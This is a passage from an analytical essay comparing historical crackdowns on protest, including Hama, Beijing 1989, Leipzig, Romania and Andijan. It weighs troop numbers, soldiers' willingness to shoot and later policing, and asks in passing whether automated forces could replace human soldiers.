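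South Korea's generals also chose their troops with some care, though not by religion. Officers close to Chun commanded the special forces. The army surrounded Gwangju with soldiers from other provinces, which it said was to guard against defection and sympathy with the local population.

A ruler who chooses loyal units has less need of a reserve to watch them in case they refuse orders. But the usable force is then only as large as the trusted group, and its commander becomes dangerous. In March 1984, two years after Hama, Rifaat used the Defence Companies to move against the president, who had been seriously ill. Tens of thousands of soldiers loyal to one brother or the other confronted each other in Damascus. Rifaat backed down and went into exile, and the president disbanded the Companies. The troops who had saved the government were partly loyal to Rifaat, and they had come close to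 overthrowing its leader, much as Bonaparte had overthrown the Directory.

### Does Hama belong in the argument?

Hama is weak evidence about unarmed protest. The soldiers were fighting armed opponents, and most of the dead were residents caught in a besieged city who, unlike people on a march, could not reach safety by going home.

Hama is also a poor example of a small force, at least relative to the city. It is easier to call the force small relative to the country, since its twelve thousand soldiers amounted to little more than one for every thousand Syrians, and by destroying one city they ended a national insurgency. But they could concentrate on Hama only because no other city rose in support. The rest of the army and several intelligence services were keeping order elsewhere, and an armoured division had occupied Aleppo for about a year from the spring of 1980. The insurgents were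 also in disarray before the siege began.

Hama supports a narrower claim, that a government with obedient troops can destroy an armed revolt in one city if it is willing to kill thousands of civilians. It also fits the exception Kalyvas makes for dictators who face no rival army, because Syrians had no other side to join after February 1982.

### Quiet, revolt and the fall of the Assads

Most of the surviving insurgents fled abroad, and the Brotherhood split. Assad ruled until his death in 2000, when his son Bashar succeeded him. The massacre alone cannot explain the long quiet, because informers and secret police remained everywhere and membership of the Brotherhood was still a capital crime.

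In March 2011 people in Hama joined the protests spreading through Syria. Security forces killed dozens of them in early June and then largely withdrew from the city, and the crowds grew. Activists claimed that more than 400,000 people demonstrated on 1 July. That figure is probably too high for a city of Hama's size, but the protest was among the largest in the country. Older Syrians had warned the young that the government was ready to "do Hama again". The army returned in force and suppressed the protests by early August, killing more than 200 people, while the uprising elsewhere turned into civil war.

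Rebel forces captured Hama on 5 December 2024, and their leader said they had come to "cleanse the wound" of forty years before. Three days later they took Damascus and Bashar al-Assad fled. His family had held power for almost 43 years after the massacre, which suggests that the killing had worked for them. They fell to an armed force after thirteen years of war, while their Russian and Iranian protectors were busy elsewhere, and not because of the memory of Hama alone. Rifaat al-Assad died in January 2026, aged 88, without having stood trial for Hama.

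### Does fear last across generations?

Most of those who marched in Hama in 2011 were children in 1982 or not yet born, but research on other countries suggests that fear does not simply disappear with the generation that learned it.

The closest parallel is Algeria, where a civil war in the 1990s killed at least 100,000 people. In 2019 a mass movement known as the Hirak forced out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. *Ghosts of the Black Decade*, by Kilavuz, Grewal and Kubinec, compares the locations of the wartime massacres with an online survey of more than 18,000 Algerians taken during the protests. People from areas with more killing were less likely to have protested and more afraid of repression. About six months into the movement the government turned from concessions to arrests, and turnout fell. Those who kept protesting were more likely to come from the areas that had suffered most.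 They also had stronger grievances, and some had lost a relative in the war.

The violence thus seems to have left many people too afraid to leave home, but also angered those who did protest, making them harder to deter. However, these are correlations based on self-reported behaviour. Both sides had also committed massacres in Algeria, so the grievances were not all against the state.

Studies of communist countries reviewed by Kilavuz and colleagues suggest that the lasting effect of repression can depend on how strong the state seems. Zhukov and Talibova found that communities hit harder by Stalin's terror still vote less, and Wang found that parts of China with more violence during the Cultural Revolution now protest less. But Rozenas and Zhukov found that the Ukrainian communities that suffered most from Stalin's famine avoided dissent only while Soviet power seemed strong. They mobilised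 when it weakened, under German occupation and again when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Hama fits this last pattern fairly well. Its people stayed quiet while the threat was credible and protested in enormous numbers during the weeks when the security forces had withdrawn. If the pattern is general, a massacre can deter people who never saw it, but only while they believe the government could do it again. Sustaining that belief for thirty years took a large and permanent police state. A small force that appears once and leaves would not obviously have the same effect.

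### What observers concluded at the time

American officials in Seoul thought the violence in Gwangju was a mistake as well as a crime. The ambassador, William Gleysteen, concluded that overreaction by the special forces was the basic cause of the tragedy. General John Wickham, who commanded the joint American and South Korean forces, warned on 24 May that using soldiers to solve political problems usually made matters worse and might lead to mutiny, though no mutiny followed. After the army retook the city, its commanders reported a well-conducted operation with light casualties, apart from 30 people killed after refusing to surrender their arms. The next day, Gleysteen wrote to Washington that he saw a "definite possibility of long-term instability" if Chun's group continued on its course. The United States Government statement records all these judgments, of which Gleysteen's warning of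 instability proved the most accurate, though only after seven years.

Observers of Hama mostly concluded that Assad had won. Thomas Friedman, an American reporter who visited the ruins a few months later, named the lesson "Hama rules" in *From Beirut to Jerusalem* (1989), by which he meant no rules at all. In his account, Assad and his enemies each expected to be destroyed if they lost, so neither accepted any limit on what they might do to win, and Assad wanted the rest of Syria to remember what had happened. People have since used the phrase for the belief that enough killing will end any revolt. Friedman was describing how a particular ruler understood power, and he did not claim that a few soldiers could do the work of many.

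## Beijing, Leipzig and Romania in 1989

In 1989 the communist governments of China, East Germany and Romania faced mass protest. The Chinese army shot its way into Beijing, and the Communist Party is still in power. East German officials had armed men ready in Leipzig but let the crowd pass, and the ruling party lost control of the country within weeks. Romanian troops fired on crowds for several days and then changed sides. People often cite Beijing as proof that a government survives if it is willing to shoot, and the three cases together lend that belief some support. But Beijing is poor evidence that a few shooters are enough, because the government deployed about 200,000 soldiers.

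### How Wu Renhua counted the troops

The Chinese government has not published the size of the force. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests and fled the country the following year, produced the most detailed reconstruction. In *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’*, Wu (2017) puts the total at over 200,000.

Wu began with government propaganda from 1989 and 1990, which celebrated the crackdown and listed the units and soldiers who had won awards for it. The real names of Chinese units are secret, so the lists used five-digit codes. Wu told Cao in *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre* that he matched the codes to units by reading websites where veterans look for old comrades, joining their private chat groups and checking notices of military appointments. He identified parts of 14 of the army's 24 group armies, each made up of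 several divisions. Six came from the Beijing military region, four from Jinan, three from Shenyang and one from Nanjing. The other forces were an airborne corps, an artillery division, a tank division, two guard divisions and the paramilitary armed police.

The list of units is probably reliable, since the government had little reason to reward soldiers who were not there. The headcount is less certain. Most group armies sent only some of their units, so Wu had to add up the estimated sizes of those that entered Beijing, and he never obtained their internal reports. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) gives a range of 180,000 to 250,000. Other estimates run from 150,000 to 350,000. Even the lowest estimate is more than seven times the size of the force that retook Gwangju.

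Whether this force was large for its task depends on whom the soldiers were facing. According to Probe International (2025), 3,000 protesters were left in Tiananmen Square by early June, or one for every 67 soldiers. But Su's *Deadly Decision in Beijing* cites a figure of more than 1.2 million people on the streets on 17 May, about six for every soldier in the eventual force. Beijing had about ten million inhabitants, or about 20 soldiers per thousand people, which is slightly below the ratio in the retaking of Gwangju and a third of the ratio at Hama. The comparison with the whole city is the most useful, because ordinary residents had stopped the army from reaching the square.

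### Two attempts to reach the square

The protests began on 15 April, after the death of Hu Yaobang, a former party leader whom students admired as a reformer. By mid-May students were on hunger strike in the square. Deng Xiaoping was semi-retired but still chaired the commission that controlled the army. On 17 May he summoned the party's top leaders to his home and pressed for martial law. Su reports that two of the five members of the party's highest committee supported it, two opposed it and one agreed after hesitating. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, refused to enforce the decision.

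Martial law began in Beijing on 20 May. Columns of troops approached the city from several directions with orders not to shoot, and tens of thousands of residents blocked their way. Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier, told Jacobs and Buckley that students surrounded his convoy of 10,000 men for three days. Residents brought the soldiers food and took them to the toilet while arguing for the students' cause. Commanders worried that the men might waver and withdrew them to camps outside the city for about ten days of political instruction.

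Before dawn on 3 June, residents again stopped soldiers trying to enter the city. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the troops as bedraggled and pitiful. Some foreign defence experts thought the army was testing how residents would react, while others thought it was reluctantly trying to retake the square without force.

Later that day the orders changed, and troops were to take the square by the next morning "at any cost". Wu told Jacobs and Buckley that the leaders approved live fire between about 9:30 and 10 p.m. Commanders passed the order on by word of mouth, and it probably never reached some units. It did not make clear whether soldiers should fire into the air or at people. The 38th Group Army, advancing from the west along the extension of Chang'an Avenue, began shooting people at about 10:30. Wang Yongli, who was riding with it, recalled that civilians threw bricks and bottles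 and attacked vehicles with iron bars, and that the soldiers first shot into the air and then at the crowd, although nobody had told them to.

Troops had surrounded the square by about 2 a.m. The several thousand students still there negotiated a way out and left before dawn. A tank later drove into a group of them as they walked back to their campuses, killing 11.

Robin Munro, a human rights observer who stayed in Tiananmen Square that night, wrote in The Nation's *Remembering Tiananmen Square* that most of the dead were workers and other residents killed on the approach roads in western Beijing. Several dozen people died near the square and a few in it. A victims' report from Human Rights in China includes a nine-year-old boy shot in the chest near the Fuxingmen flyover, on the western approach.

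The Chinese government reported about 200 civilian deaths, including 36 students. It also reported the deaths of 23 soldiers and armed police, according to Wortzel (2019) in *The Tiananmen Massacre Remembered at 30 Years*. In August 1989, Amnesty International estimated that at least 1,000 civilians had died between 3 and 9 June, a figure quoted by Fei in *“The Tiananmen Massacre” or “The Beijing June Fourth Massacre”?* Su puts the deaths in the thousands. A total of 1,000 would be one death for every 10,000 Beijing residents, less than half the rate in Gwangju.

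The contrast between May and June is the best evidence in the Chinese case that willingness to kill can matter more than numbers. In May a very large force under orders not to shoot could not get through the city, but in June the army did so overnight. By then more units had arrived, the soldiers had spent days hearing that the protesters were enemies of the party, and the crowds were smaller. But all of this was already true when the army's attempt before dawn on 3 June failed, so the gunfire that night probably made the difference.

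### What share of the force did the killing

Nobody has counted the shots fired by each unit, so the only guide is where people died. The worst killing was along the route of the 38th Group Army. It was originally ordered in May to send 15,000 soldiers. If about that many took part in June, they made up 7.5% of Wu's total. Airborne troops coming in from the south also fired, and the leading regiments of the tank division killed people too. Including them would raise the share, probably to no more than a fifth. Even fewer soldiers personally shot at people. Li Xiaoming, an officer in another group army, later guessed that it was fewer than one soldier in a thousand.

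The 38th Group Army, a minority of the troops, broke the resistance on the main route, which partly supports the argument that the other 185,000 soldiers were unnecessary. But other columns were coming in from every side, so residents could not all gather on one road to stop the 38th. Afterwards the army also needed a holding force for a city of ten million. The square stayed closed for two weeks, and martial law lasted until January 1990.

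Several units avoided the fighting:

- Three of the tank division's five regiments stopped when residents blocked them, and reached the square only on 5 June. Wu told Cao that their commanders had not been willing to hurt people.
- Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division, kept most of his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended that the radio had broken down.
- The commanders of the 28th Group Army would not attack an angry crowd in western Beijing. Their soldiers abandoned their vehicles, and residents burned 74 of them.

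None of this saved the protest, because other units had already taken the square. In Petrograd in 1917, one mutiny set off others within hours. In Beijing, the reluctant units mostly stood aside rather than joining the protesters, so soldiers elsewhere who were considering refusing had no mutiny to join.

### The general who refused

Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, was the most senior officer known to have refused orders. The army tried him in secret. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990, and a six-hour recording of it appeared online in November 2025.

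Xu was in hospital in Beijing with kidney stones when his superiors summoned him on 18 May 1989. They ordered his army to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. According to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he said he had objected that this was a mass political movement and should be settled mainly by political means. If the government had to use force, the police and armed police should be enough, and any field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said that in a war it was clear who the enemy was, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He feared large-scale bloodshed and warned that anyone who carried out such a task might become "a sinner of history".

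Xu refused less than his later reputation suggests. He telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, the party's representative in the command, but said he could not carry it out himself. He told the court that he had believed the unit should obey but had not wanted to take part personally. Witnesses testified that he had also objected to the party, rather than the state, issuing such an order. Xu denied this, though he had good reason to play down what he had said, and the prosecution had reason to exaggerate it. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, thinks Xu probably did suggest a role for the national legislature but did not question the party's command of the army. Xu is also famous for demanding a written order, but at the trial he said he had only remarked that one would be better, because his memory was poor.

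Xu's superiors criticised him severely and made him pass the order on. Fellow officers then went to the hospital and changed his mind. The next day Xu agreed to lead the troops and started giving instructions, but Yang Shangkun, China's president and Deng's closest military ally, had decided the night before to remove him. Torigian thinks Yang wanted to make an example of Xu and prevent him from wavering again at a more critical moment. Officers of the 38th gathered to condemn their former commander and promise obedience. Xu later received a five-year prison sentence.

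The army whose commander had refused went on to do much of the killing. A commander's refusal could therefore be quite easy to overcome, at least when he did not ask anyone to follow him. An automated force would still have commanders who could refuse as he did.

### Why the government sent so many

Xu's notes of the 18 May briefing, which the prosecutor read out in court, mention a deployment of 50,000 troops. If that was the whole planned force, his army was to supply almost a third of it, and the force later grew fourfold. But the figure may have covered only a first wave or a single region. By one account, senior commanders told Deng at about the same time that they would mobilise 180,000 troops. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came after Xu refused, which makes it harder to decide between the explanations.

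The simplest explanation is that Beijing was a large city where many people were willing to block roads. It is well documented that residents stopped the first columns and that more units arrived afterwards. We can infer, with only a small leap, that the leaders sent more units because residents had blocked the first ones.

Another explanation is that the leaders wanted extra troops in case some refused orders. Jacobs and Buckley conclude from army documents smuggled out of China that Xu's stand made party elders afraid of a split in the military and prompted them to mobilise a huge force. There is plenty of evidence of this fear. Seven retired generals signed a letter opposing the use of troops in the city. Zhang Gang, a former party researcher, said that the leaders disconnected many of the special telephones that linked senior officials. On 31 May the general in charge of political work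 told officers that some soldiers had "all kinds of views and doubts". We don't know how many extra troops the leaders mobilised because of this fear, so anyone who subtracts them to estimate how many machines a government would need has to guess the number.

Fear of a coup is a related but separate explanation for the size of the deployment, because troops guarding against a coup must be ready to fight other soldiers. Wu devotes a section of his book to the army's precautions against coups and mutinies. Li Xiaoming recalled taking extra ammunition because he thought his unit might have to fight the 38th Group Army. For several days after the massacre, foreign military attachés thought some units might attack those occupying the city, but the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that no civil war came. The fear of fighting within the army is well documented, but its effect on the size of the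 deployment is again inferred.

Deng may also have wanted the whole army to share responsibility. The troops came from four of China's seven military regions, so few senior commanders could later blame the massacre on somebody else. This would have helped Deng whether or not he planned it. The only evidence that he did plan it is the mixture of units, which the other explanations also account for.

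Yang Su, a sociologist who took part in the movement, argues in *Military Operation as Symbolic Display of Power* (2023), a chapter of his book, that the deployment was mainly a display of authority, since clearing the square and securing the city "would have required much less". In his account, Deng was trying to remove Zhao, his chosen successor, without letting conservative elders replace Zhao with an opponent of economic reform, and commanding a vast army showed both sides that Deng was in charge. Su also notes in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Yang Su's Deadly Decision in Beijing* (2023) that, at the height of the crisis, Deng privately said there was no unrest among the peasants and little among the workers.

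Zhang's review of *Deadly Decision in Beijing* argues that Su credits Deng with too much calculation and that the crackdown grew out of conflicts in an unpredictable crisis. Su's argument about numbers is also weak because, although a few thousand students would not have needed 200,000 soldiers, other people in the city had already kept the army from reaching them. A smaller force might have succeeded if it had opened fire sooner, but that is the claim in dispute, and nobody tried it.

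Su and the historian Jeremy Brown also think that the movement could have died out without the army. The crowd in the square had shrunk sharply in the 18 days since 17 May, which broadly fits the usual fading of protests that Cantoni and colleagues describe. Other scholars disagree. Minxin Pei, whom Su quotes, calls 1989 the regime's "closest brush with death" and credits the army with saving it. If Brown and Su are right, the massacre broke a protest that was already fading, and Beijing is weaker evidence than it seems that gunfire can break mass protest.

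Resistance in the city and doubts about the army's obedience are the best supported of these explanations. They are hard to separate because the delay on the roads gave residents three days to try to win the soldiers over.

### Arrests, purges and the quiet that followed

Despite the shooting, workers and other residents went on protesting in Beijing for a time after 4 June, as did people in other cities. In Shanghai, where protesters had blocked the streets, the city government used organised groups of workers instead of the army to clear the barricades.

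A nationwide campaign of arrests and investigations followed. *六四镇压受害者状况民间报告* (Jiang, 2009), a Chinese report on the victims, estimates that the massacre and the campaign harmed tens of thousands of people, including the dead and wounded, bereaved families, people sent to prison or labour camps, and others who suffered political persecution. Within two weeks of the massacre, a court had sentenced eight people to death for attacking troops and military vehicles. Employers and universities made people account for what they had done that spring. Zhao lost his post at the top of the party and remained under house arrest until he died in 2005.

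The gunfire explains why the streets of Beijing emptied in early June. It explains less of the quiet in places where no soldier had fired, although people there knew what had happened in the capital. The arrests and investigations reached individuals all over the country and were much more selective than the shooting. They also needed courts, prisons, informers and a party branch in almost every workplace. For the first two or three years, they probably explain at least as much of the quiet as the massacre does, though the memory of the massacre must have made them more frightening. The massacre and the arrests came so close together that nobody can measure their effects separately.

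Other causes become important over a longer period. The removal of Zhao and his allies left later protesters with fewer sympathisers in the leadership. Rapid economic growth after 1992 gave many people a reason to accept party rule. The government also built up its riot police, having learned in 1989 how badly equipped they were. In a report quoted by Jacobs and Buckley, the armed police regretted their lack of tear gas, shields and helmets. The crackdown succeeded by the measures of dispersal, demobilisation and regime survival, but it involved one of the largest military deployments ever used against protesters, followed by decades of policing.

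### Leipzig: an order that nobody gave

East Germany's parliament had publicly supported the Chinese crackdown. When protest spread at home that autumn, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, considered what Su calls "the Beijing solution".

On Monday 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig after prayers for peace in the city's churches. Around 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen were on duty or standing by, roughly one for every nine marchers. Three days earlier a local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander promising to defend socialism with weapons if necessary, and many people set out that evening expecting shooting.

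Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in Leipzig, telephoned Berlin for instructions but got no clear answer. At about 6:30 p.m. he and the police chief decided to let the march go ahead, and the police received orders to act only in self-defence. By the time Egon Krenz, the national leader responsible for security, called back to approve the decision, the march was nearly over. Three other local party officials had already signed an appeal for calm with the conductor Kurt Masur. The following Monday about 120,000 people marched. Honecker lost his post two days later, the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and in March 1990 the party lost a free election.

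Leipzig supports Slantchev and Matush's argument that repression in Eastern Europe failed because governments did not order it. The city had forces available, and they were much larger relative to the crowd than Dyer's riflemen were at Amritsar. No one can know whether they would have obeyed. Some militia members reportedly did not turn up, but police in East Berlin had beaten and arrested demonstrators that weekend without notable refusals.

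In Leipzig, the crowd was larger than the authorities had planned for, and Hackenberg could not have stopped it without risking a massacre. Its size was therefore one reason he was unwilling to stop it, which makes it harder to treat numbers and willingness as rival explanations. The leaders in Berlin also could not expect Soviet help if a massacre led to a wider revolt, because the Soviet Union had made it clear that its more than 300,000 troops in East Germany would stay in their barracks. More obedient shooters would not have changed the outcome as long as the same officials had to decide whether to use them.

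### Romania: soldiers who fired and then changed sides

In Romania, President Nicolae Ceaușescu did give the order to shoot. In mid-December, people in Timișoara gathered to stop the authorities from evicting László Tőkés, a Protestant pastor from the Hungarian minority, and the gathering became a revolt against Ceaușescu. Soldiers and security forces opened fire on 17 December and killed about 70 people in the city before he fell. That is roughly one death for every 5,000 of the city's some 330,000 inhabitants, about twice the rate in Beijing if 1,000 people died there.

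The killing did not keep people at home for long. Foreign radio stations broadcast rumours of thousands of dead. On 20 December workers from Timișoara's factories went on strike and filled the city centre, and the army returned to barracks. The next day a crowd in Bucharest heckled Ceaușescu at a televised rally he had called to show that he had public support. Troops killed about 50 people in the capital that night, but even larger crowds came out in the morning.

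The army abandoned Ceaușescu on 22 December. The defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound that day. Investigators later concluded that it was suicide, but many people believed at the time that Ceaușescu had had him killed for refusing to shoot. Milea's successor, General Victor Stănculescu, ordered the troops back to barracks. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter at about noon, five days after the first shootings, and a firing squad executed him and his wife on 25 December. Roughly 1,100 people died in the revolution, most of them in confused fighting after he fled.

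Romania is the hardest of the three cases to reconcile with the claim that willingness to kill decides the outcome. Ceaușescu was willing, his soldiers at first obeyed him, and they killed a larger share of Timișoara's people than the Chinese army did of Beijing's. If protests tended to collapse once the death rate passed a threshold, Timișoara's would have been more likely to collapse than Beijing's. The army's willingness later ran out, but using that to defend the claim changes it, because the force then has to keep killing for as long as people keep coming back. The strikes and the size of the crowds affected how long the Romanian army would go on.

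The timing probably mattered too. By December communist governments had already fallen across Eastern Europe, so a Romanian officer could expect that a new government might soon put him on trial, while a Chinese officer in June had little reason to think so. Deng also had many other units to use if one failed, and his colleagues had replaced a doubtful commander two weeks before the shooting. Ceaușescu lost his defence minister during the crisis and had to rely on a successor who abandoned him within hours.

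Automated forces might have kept firing in Bucharest on 22 December, unless the general in charge had called them off as Stănculescu called off the soldiers. Stănculescu had helped direct the repression in Timișoara only days earlier. Changing sides benefited him for years. In 1990 he became defence minister in the new government, led by Ion Iliescu, a former senior communist, and a court did not convict him for his part in the Timișoara killings until 2008.

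## Andijan in 2005 and the Arab uprisings of 2011 to 2013

Andijan, a city of more than 300,000 people in eastern Uzbekistan, is the strongest case for the claim that a small force can end an uprising if it is willing to kill. On 13 May 2005, government troops shot hundreds of people in and around the main square. The crowd did not come back, and the government stayed in power. The main weakness of this case is that nobody outside the Uzbek government knows how many troops took part.

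### The prison break and the crowd

The revolt grew out of the trial of 23 local businessmen for "religious extremism". The men employed thousands of people in a poor region, and many residents thought the charges were false. Supporters gathered quietly outside the court every day, and by 12 May they numbered about 2,000.

Human Rights Watch's *Bullets Were Falling Like Rain*, the fullest account of what followed, draws on interviews with more than fifty participants and witnesses. Around midnight, after police had arrested some of the protesters, between 50 and 100 men attacked a police station and a barracks and took weapons. They broke into the prison and freed the businessmen and hundreds of other inmates. As many as 30 attackers may have died in a gun battle outside the security service's headquarters. The rest occupied the regional government building, which had a single guard, and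 during the day took at least 25 officials and police officers hostage.

The gunmen telephoned supporters and asked them to come to the square, but many people unconnected to the attack came too. By noon the crowd numbered up to 10,000 and included many women and children. People queued at a loudspeaker to complain about unemployment, corruption and unpaid wages. Human Rights Watch found that the gunmen stayed around the government building and the edges of the square, and that almost everyone else was unarmed. *Uzbek Troops Fire on Thousands at Andijan Rally*, a report by the media charity Institute for War and Peace Reporting, estimated the crowd at 20,000 by late afternoon.

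Some writers emphasize the gunmen more. Polat (2007) argues that the attacks must have taken days or weeks to plan, and that only 1,000 to 2,000 unarmed protesters joined the rebels. Hartman (2016), in *The May 2005 Andijan Uprising*, describes a confrontation between Islamic militants and Interior Ministry troops in which close to 200 people died on both sides. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of an Islamist aim, but it agrees that armed men started the revolt. Polat agrees that the troops killed many unarmed people. Andijan was therefore a small armed revolt with a large unarmed protest around it, which makes it better evidence about unarmed crowds than Hama but weaker evidence than Beijing.

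### The shooting by day and in the evening

From early morning, soldiers in military vehicles drove past the square at intervals and fired into the edge of the crowd. Human Rights Watch thinks these shootings killed more than a dozen people and possibly as many as 50. People dropped to the ground, then got up and went on with the rally, and the crowd kept growing. One man said people thought the government would arrest one or two who complained alone but would do nothing if they all gathered together. Many had also heard a rumour that President Islam Karimov was coming to listen to them.

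Shortly after 5 p.m. a much larger force opened fire without warning. Troops had blocked most of the streets and kept shooting as people tried to get away. The gunmen had put their hostages at the front of the fleeing crowd, believing that soldiers would not shoot at government officials, but only four of those hostages survived. *In Uzbekistan, Troops Close Center of Volatile Eastern City*, in the Los Angeles Times, includes one survivor's account of a crossfire, so some of the gunmen were probably shooting too. Witnesses said that soldiers killed wounded people in the street the next morning.

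The daytime shootings in Andijan count against the claim that a few willing shooters are enough to break a mass protest. Small parties of soldiers fired on a mostly unarmed crowd for hours, and the crowd grew. Only the evening's violence may have been severe enough to have that effect, but the soldiers also behaved differently then. During the day they drove off after each burst of fire, so a person who lay down for a minute could expect to survive, while in the evening they stayed. The evening force was both larger and deadlier, so the events of that day cannot separate the effect of more killing from the effect of more soldiers.

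The government at first counted 173 dead and later 187, including soldiers and gunmen, and denied that its forces had killed any civilians. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed refugees across the border for its *Report of the Mission to Kyrgyzstan* (2006), which cites an estimate of 300 to 500 dead from the OSCE, a European security organisation. The International Crisis Group's *Uzbekistan* (2005) puts the toll at possibly 750. A toll of 187 to 750 is one death for every 400 to 1,600 inhabitants. Even the official total gives a higher death rate than Gwangju's.

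### How many soldiers were there?

The size of the force is poorly documented. The only overall figure comes from Qobil Parpiev, a leader of the revolt who negotiated by telephone with the interior minister, Zokir Almatov. In *Uzbekistan* (2006), an anniversary article by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Parpiev recalls Almatov saying that he had deployed 20,000 troops in Andijan and could easily raise the number to 65,000. Almatov may well have been exaggerating, because he was trying to frighten Parpiev into leaving the country and 65,000 was close to the size of Uzbekistan's entire armed forces.

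If the figure of 20,000 soldiers is right, Andijan had about 65 soldiers for every thousand inhabitants, slightly more than Hama, and at least as many soldiers as protesters. It would then be an example of overwhelming force.

Individual witness accounts suggest a smaller number. One journalist counted five trucks behind the armoured vehicles, and another saw 30 or 40 soldiers in a single truck, which would mean 150 to 200 men on one street. But no witness could see the whole operation. OHCHR describes roadblocks about five kilometres from the centre, and RFE/RL's *Andijon* (2015) mentions reports of columns advancing on the city from every direction. The total must have been well above a few hundred, but it could have been 2,000 or 20,000. The government has never said which units fired, and Human Rights Watch found that the main trial of alleged rebels did not clarify this.

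The government seems to have chosen soldiers it could rely on. Several witnesses told OHCHR that many of the troops were probably not from the region. The witnesses apparently assumed that local soldiers would not have shot at their own people. No unit is known to have refused to fire, although an Uzbek soldier could hardly have spoken publicly about a refusal.

### What made Andijan easier to suppress

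The government controlled the centre by nightfall. According to RFE/RL, it cleared the remaining pockets of resistance along the Kyrgyz border within 48 hours, although other press reports from the time say that troops did not retake the border town of Korasuv until 19 May. Several circumstances helped:

- **The revolt was in one city.** Apart from Korasuv, no other town rose. Human Rights Watch investigated reports of 200 deaths in Pakhtabad, a nearby town, and found no sign of unrest there.
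- **It lasted one day.** The crowd had no time to organise strikes or build an organisation that could survive the loss of the square.
- **There was no national movement.** Discontent was certainly widespread. The International Crisis Group calls the uprising the climax of six months of protests across Uzbekistan, mostly about trade rules and shortages. But Karimov had spent years destroying the opposition, and nobody was in a position to join these protests together.
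- **The government controlled the news.** Just before the assault, state television announced that nobody had died. Police then expelled journalists, confiscated their recordings and warned residents not to talk to outsiders.

Keeping the city quiet afterwards also took a lot of manpower. Ten days after the massacre, a researcher passed six checkpoints in an hour on one road into the city. The authorities hired students to patrol the streets, and neighbourhood committees watched for strangers. Human Rights Watch's *Burying the Truth* reports that from June the police detained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people for questioning, beat many of them into signing false confessions, and imprisoned at least eleven activists. State television showed people begging the president's forgiveness for going to the square.

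Karimov ruled until his death in 2016, and his prime minister succeeded him. Uzbekistan had no comparable unrest until July 2022, when at least 21 people died during protests in the region of Karakalpakstan. Andijan was thus a success for the government as measured by dispersal, demobilisation and regime survival. It may be an example of a fairly small force clearing a square, but the years of quiet depended on a police state that long predated the shooting.

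### Kyrgyzstan: cohesion and scope

On 24 March, seven weeks before the Andijan massacre, a crowd in Bishkek, the capital of neighbouring Kyrgyzstan, overthrew President Askar Akayev. Protesters angry about a disputed parliamentary election had already taken over government offices in the south, and thousands of people now marched on the presidential building. RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan* puts the number of police at about 400 and the crowd at between 5,000 and 50,000, with most estimates near the lower end. Even a crowd of 5,000 would have outnumbered the police by about 12 to one. The police did not use deadly force, and by 3 p.m. the protesters held the building. RFE/RL also quotes a witness who saw a force like a national guard standing in reserve behind the building.

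Akayev later said that he had ruled out shooting, but he may not have had the choice. That morning a reporter asked the interior minister, Keneshbek Dushebaev, what he would do if the president ordered him to shoot. Dushebaev replied that only he gave orders to the police and that he would not order them to shoot.

Crowd size explains little of the difference in outcome between Bishkek and Andijan, since the two crowds may have been about the same size. Way (2008), in *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*, calls protest size a "surprisingly poor predictor" of success across the former communist countries. Kyrgyzstan's President Akayev fled during a rally of about ten thousand, while Armenia's government survived crowds of 100,000 to 200,000 in 1996.

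In an earlier article, Way and the political scientist Steven Levitsky divide a government's ability to coerce into cohesion and scope. Cohesion is how far people inside the state obey. A government needs a lot of it for dangerous and highly visible acts, such as firing on a large crowd or stealing an election. Scope is how far a trained apparatus reaches into society. A government needs it for surveillance, infiltration and everyday police harassment, which can stop an opposition from forming. Armenia's government had both and withstood large protests, while Georgia's had neither and fell to small ones. Belarus and Ukraine had considerable scope but only moderate cohesion, so they were better at preventing opposition than at confronting it once it had grown.

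The article does not cover Uzbekistan or Kyrgyzstan, but its distinction between cohesion and scope fits both well. Akayev's government in Kyrgyzstan lacked the cohesion to shoot protesters. Karimov's government in Uzbekistan had enough cohesion to carry out the massacre in Andijan and enough scope to interrogate the city's residents afterwards. A machine force could replace the cohesion of the people who shoot, but a government with only armed machines would have little scope.

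Cohesion is a risky explanation for whether soldiers fire or run away, because it is easy to infer from that same outcome. Way partly avoids this problem by naming sources of strength that an observer can check in advance, including an established ruling party, security forces that have won a major conflict, and state control of the economy.

Kyrgyzstan's next revolt suggests what might have happened if Akayev's police had fired. His successor, Kurmanbek Bakiev, faced a similar revolt in April 2010, and this time the security forces did shoot. Some protesters also had guns. More than 80 people died, but the shooting did not save Bakiev's weak government, and he fled his office after a few hours of fighting. *A Culture of Protests*, a 2011 study that compares the country's revolts, concludes that the government's ineffective use of force angered the protesters without overwhelming them.

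### Four crackdowns in the Arab uprisings

Within months of the first revolt, which began in Tunisia in December 2010, many governments had to choose whether to use violence against protesters. *Soldiers and Societies in Revolt* (Lotito 2018) compares the six largest revolts. Tunisia's army used no violence against protesters and Egypt's used little, and both presidents fell within weeks. Lotito rates army violence as extreme in the other four countries, but their outcomes differed. The government won in Bahrain, the regime changed in Libya, Syria fell into civil war, and Yemen's president was replaced. In 2013, Egypt's security forces massacred protesters at a camp in Rabaa al-Adawiya Square in Cairo.

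| Crackdown | Forces available | Deaths | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2011 | Nearly 20,000 soldiers, police and national guards, plus about 1,500 from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 35 in two months, or 1 for every 34,000 inhabitants | The monarchy survived, but protest continued for years |
| Libya, 2011 | About 76,000 on paper, of whom perhaps 10,000 were dependable | 500 to 700 in February, or about 1 for every 10,000 | Civil war, foreign intervention and the fall of the regime |
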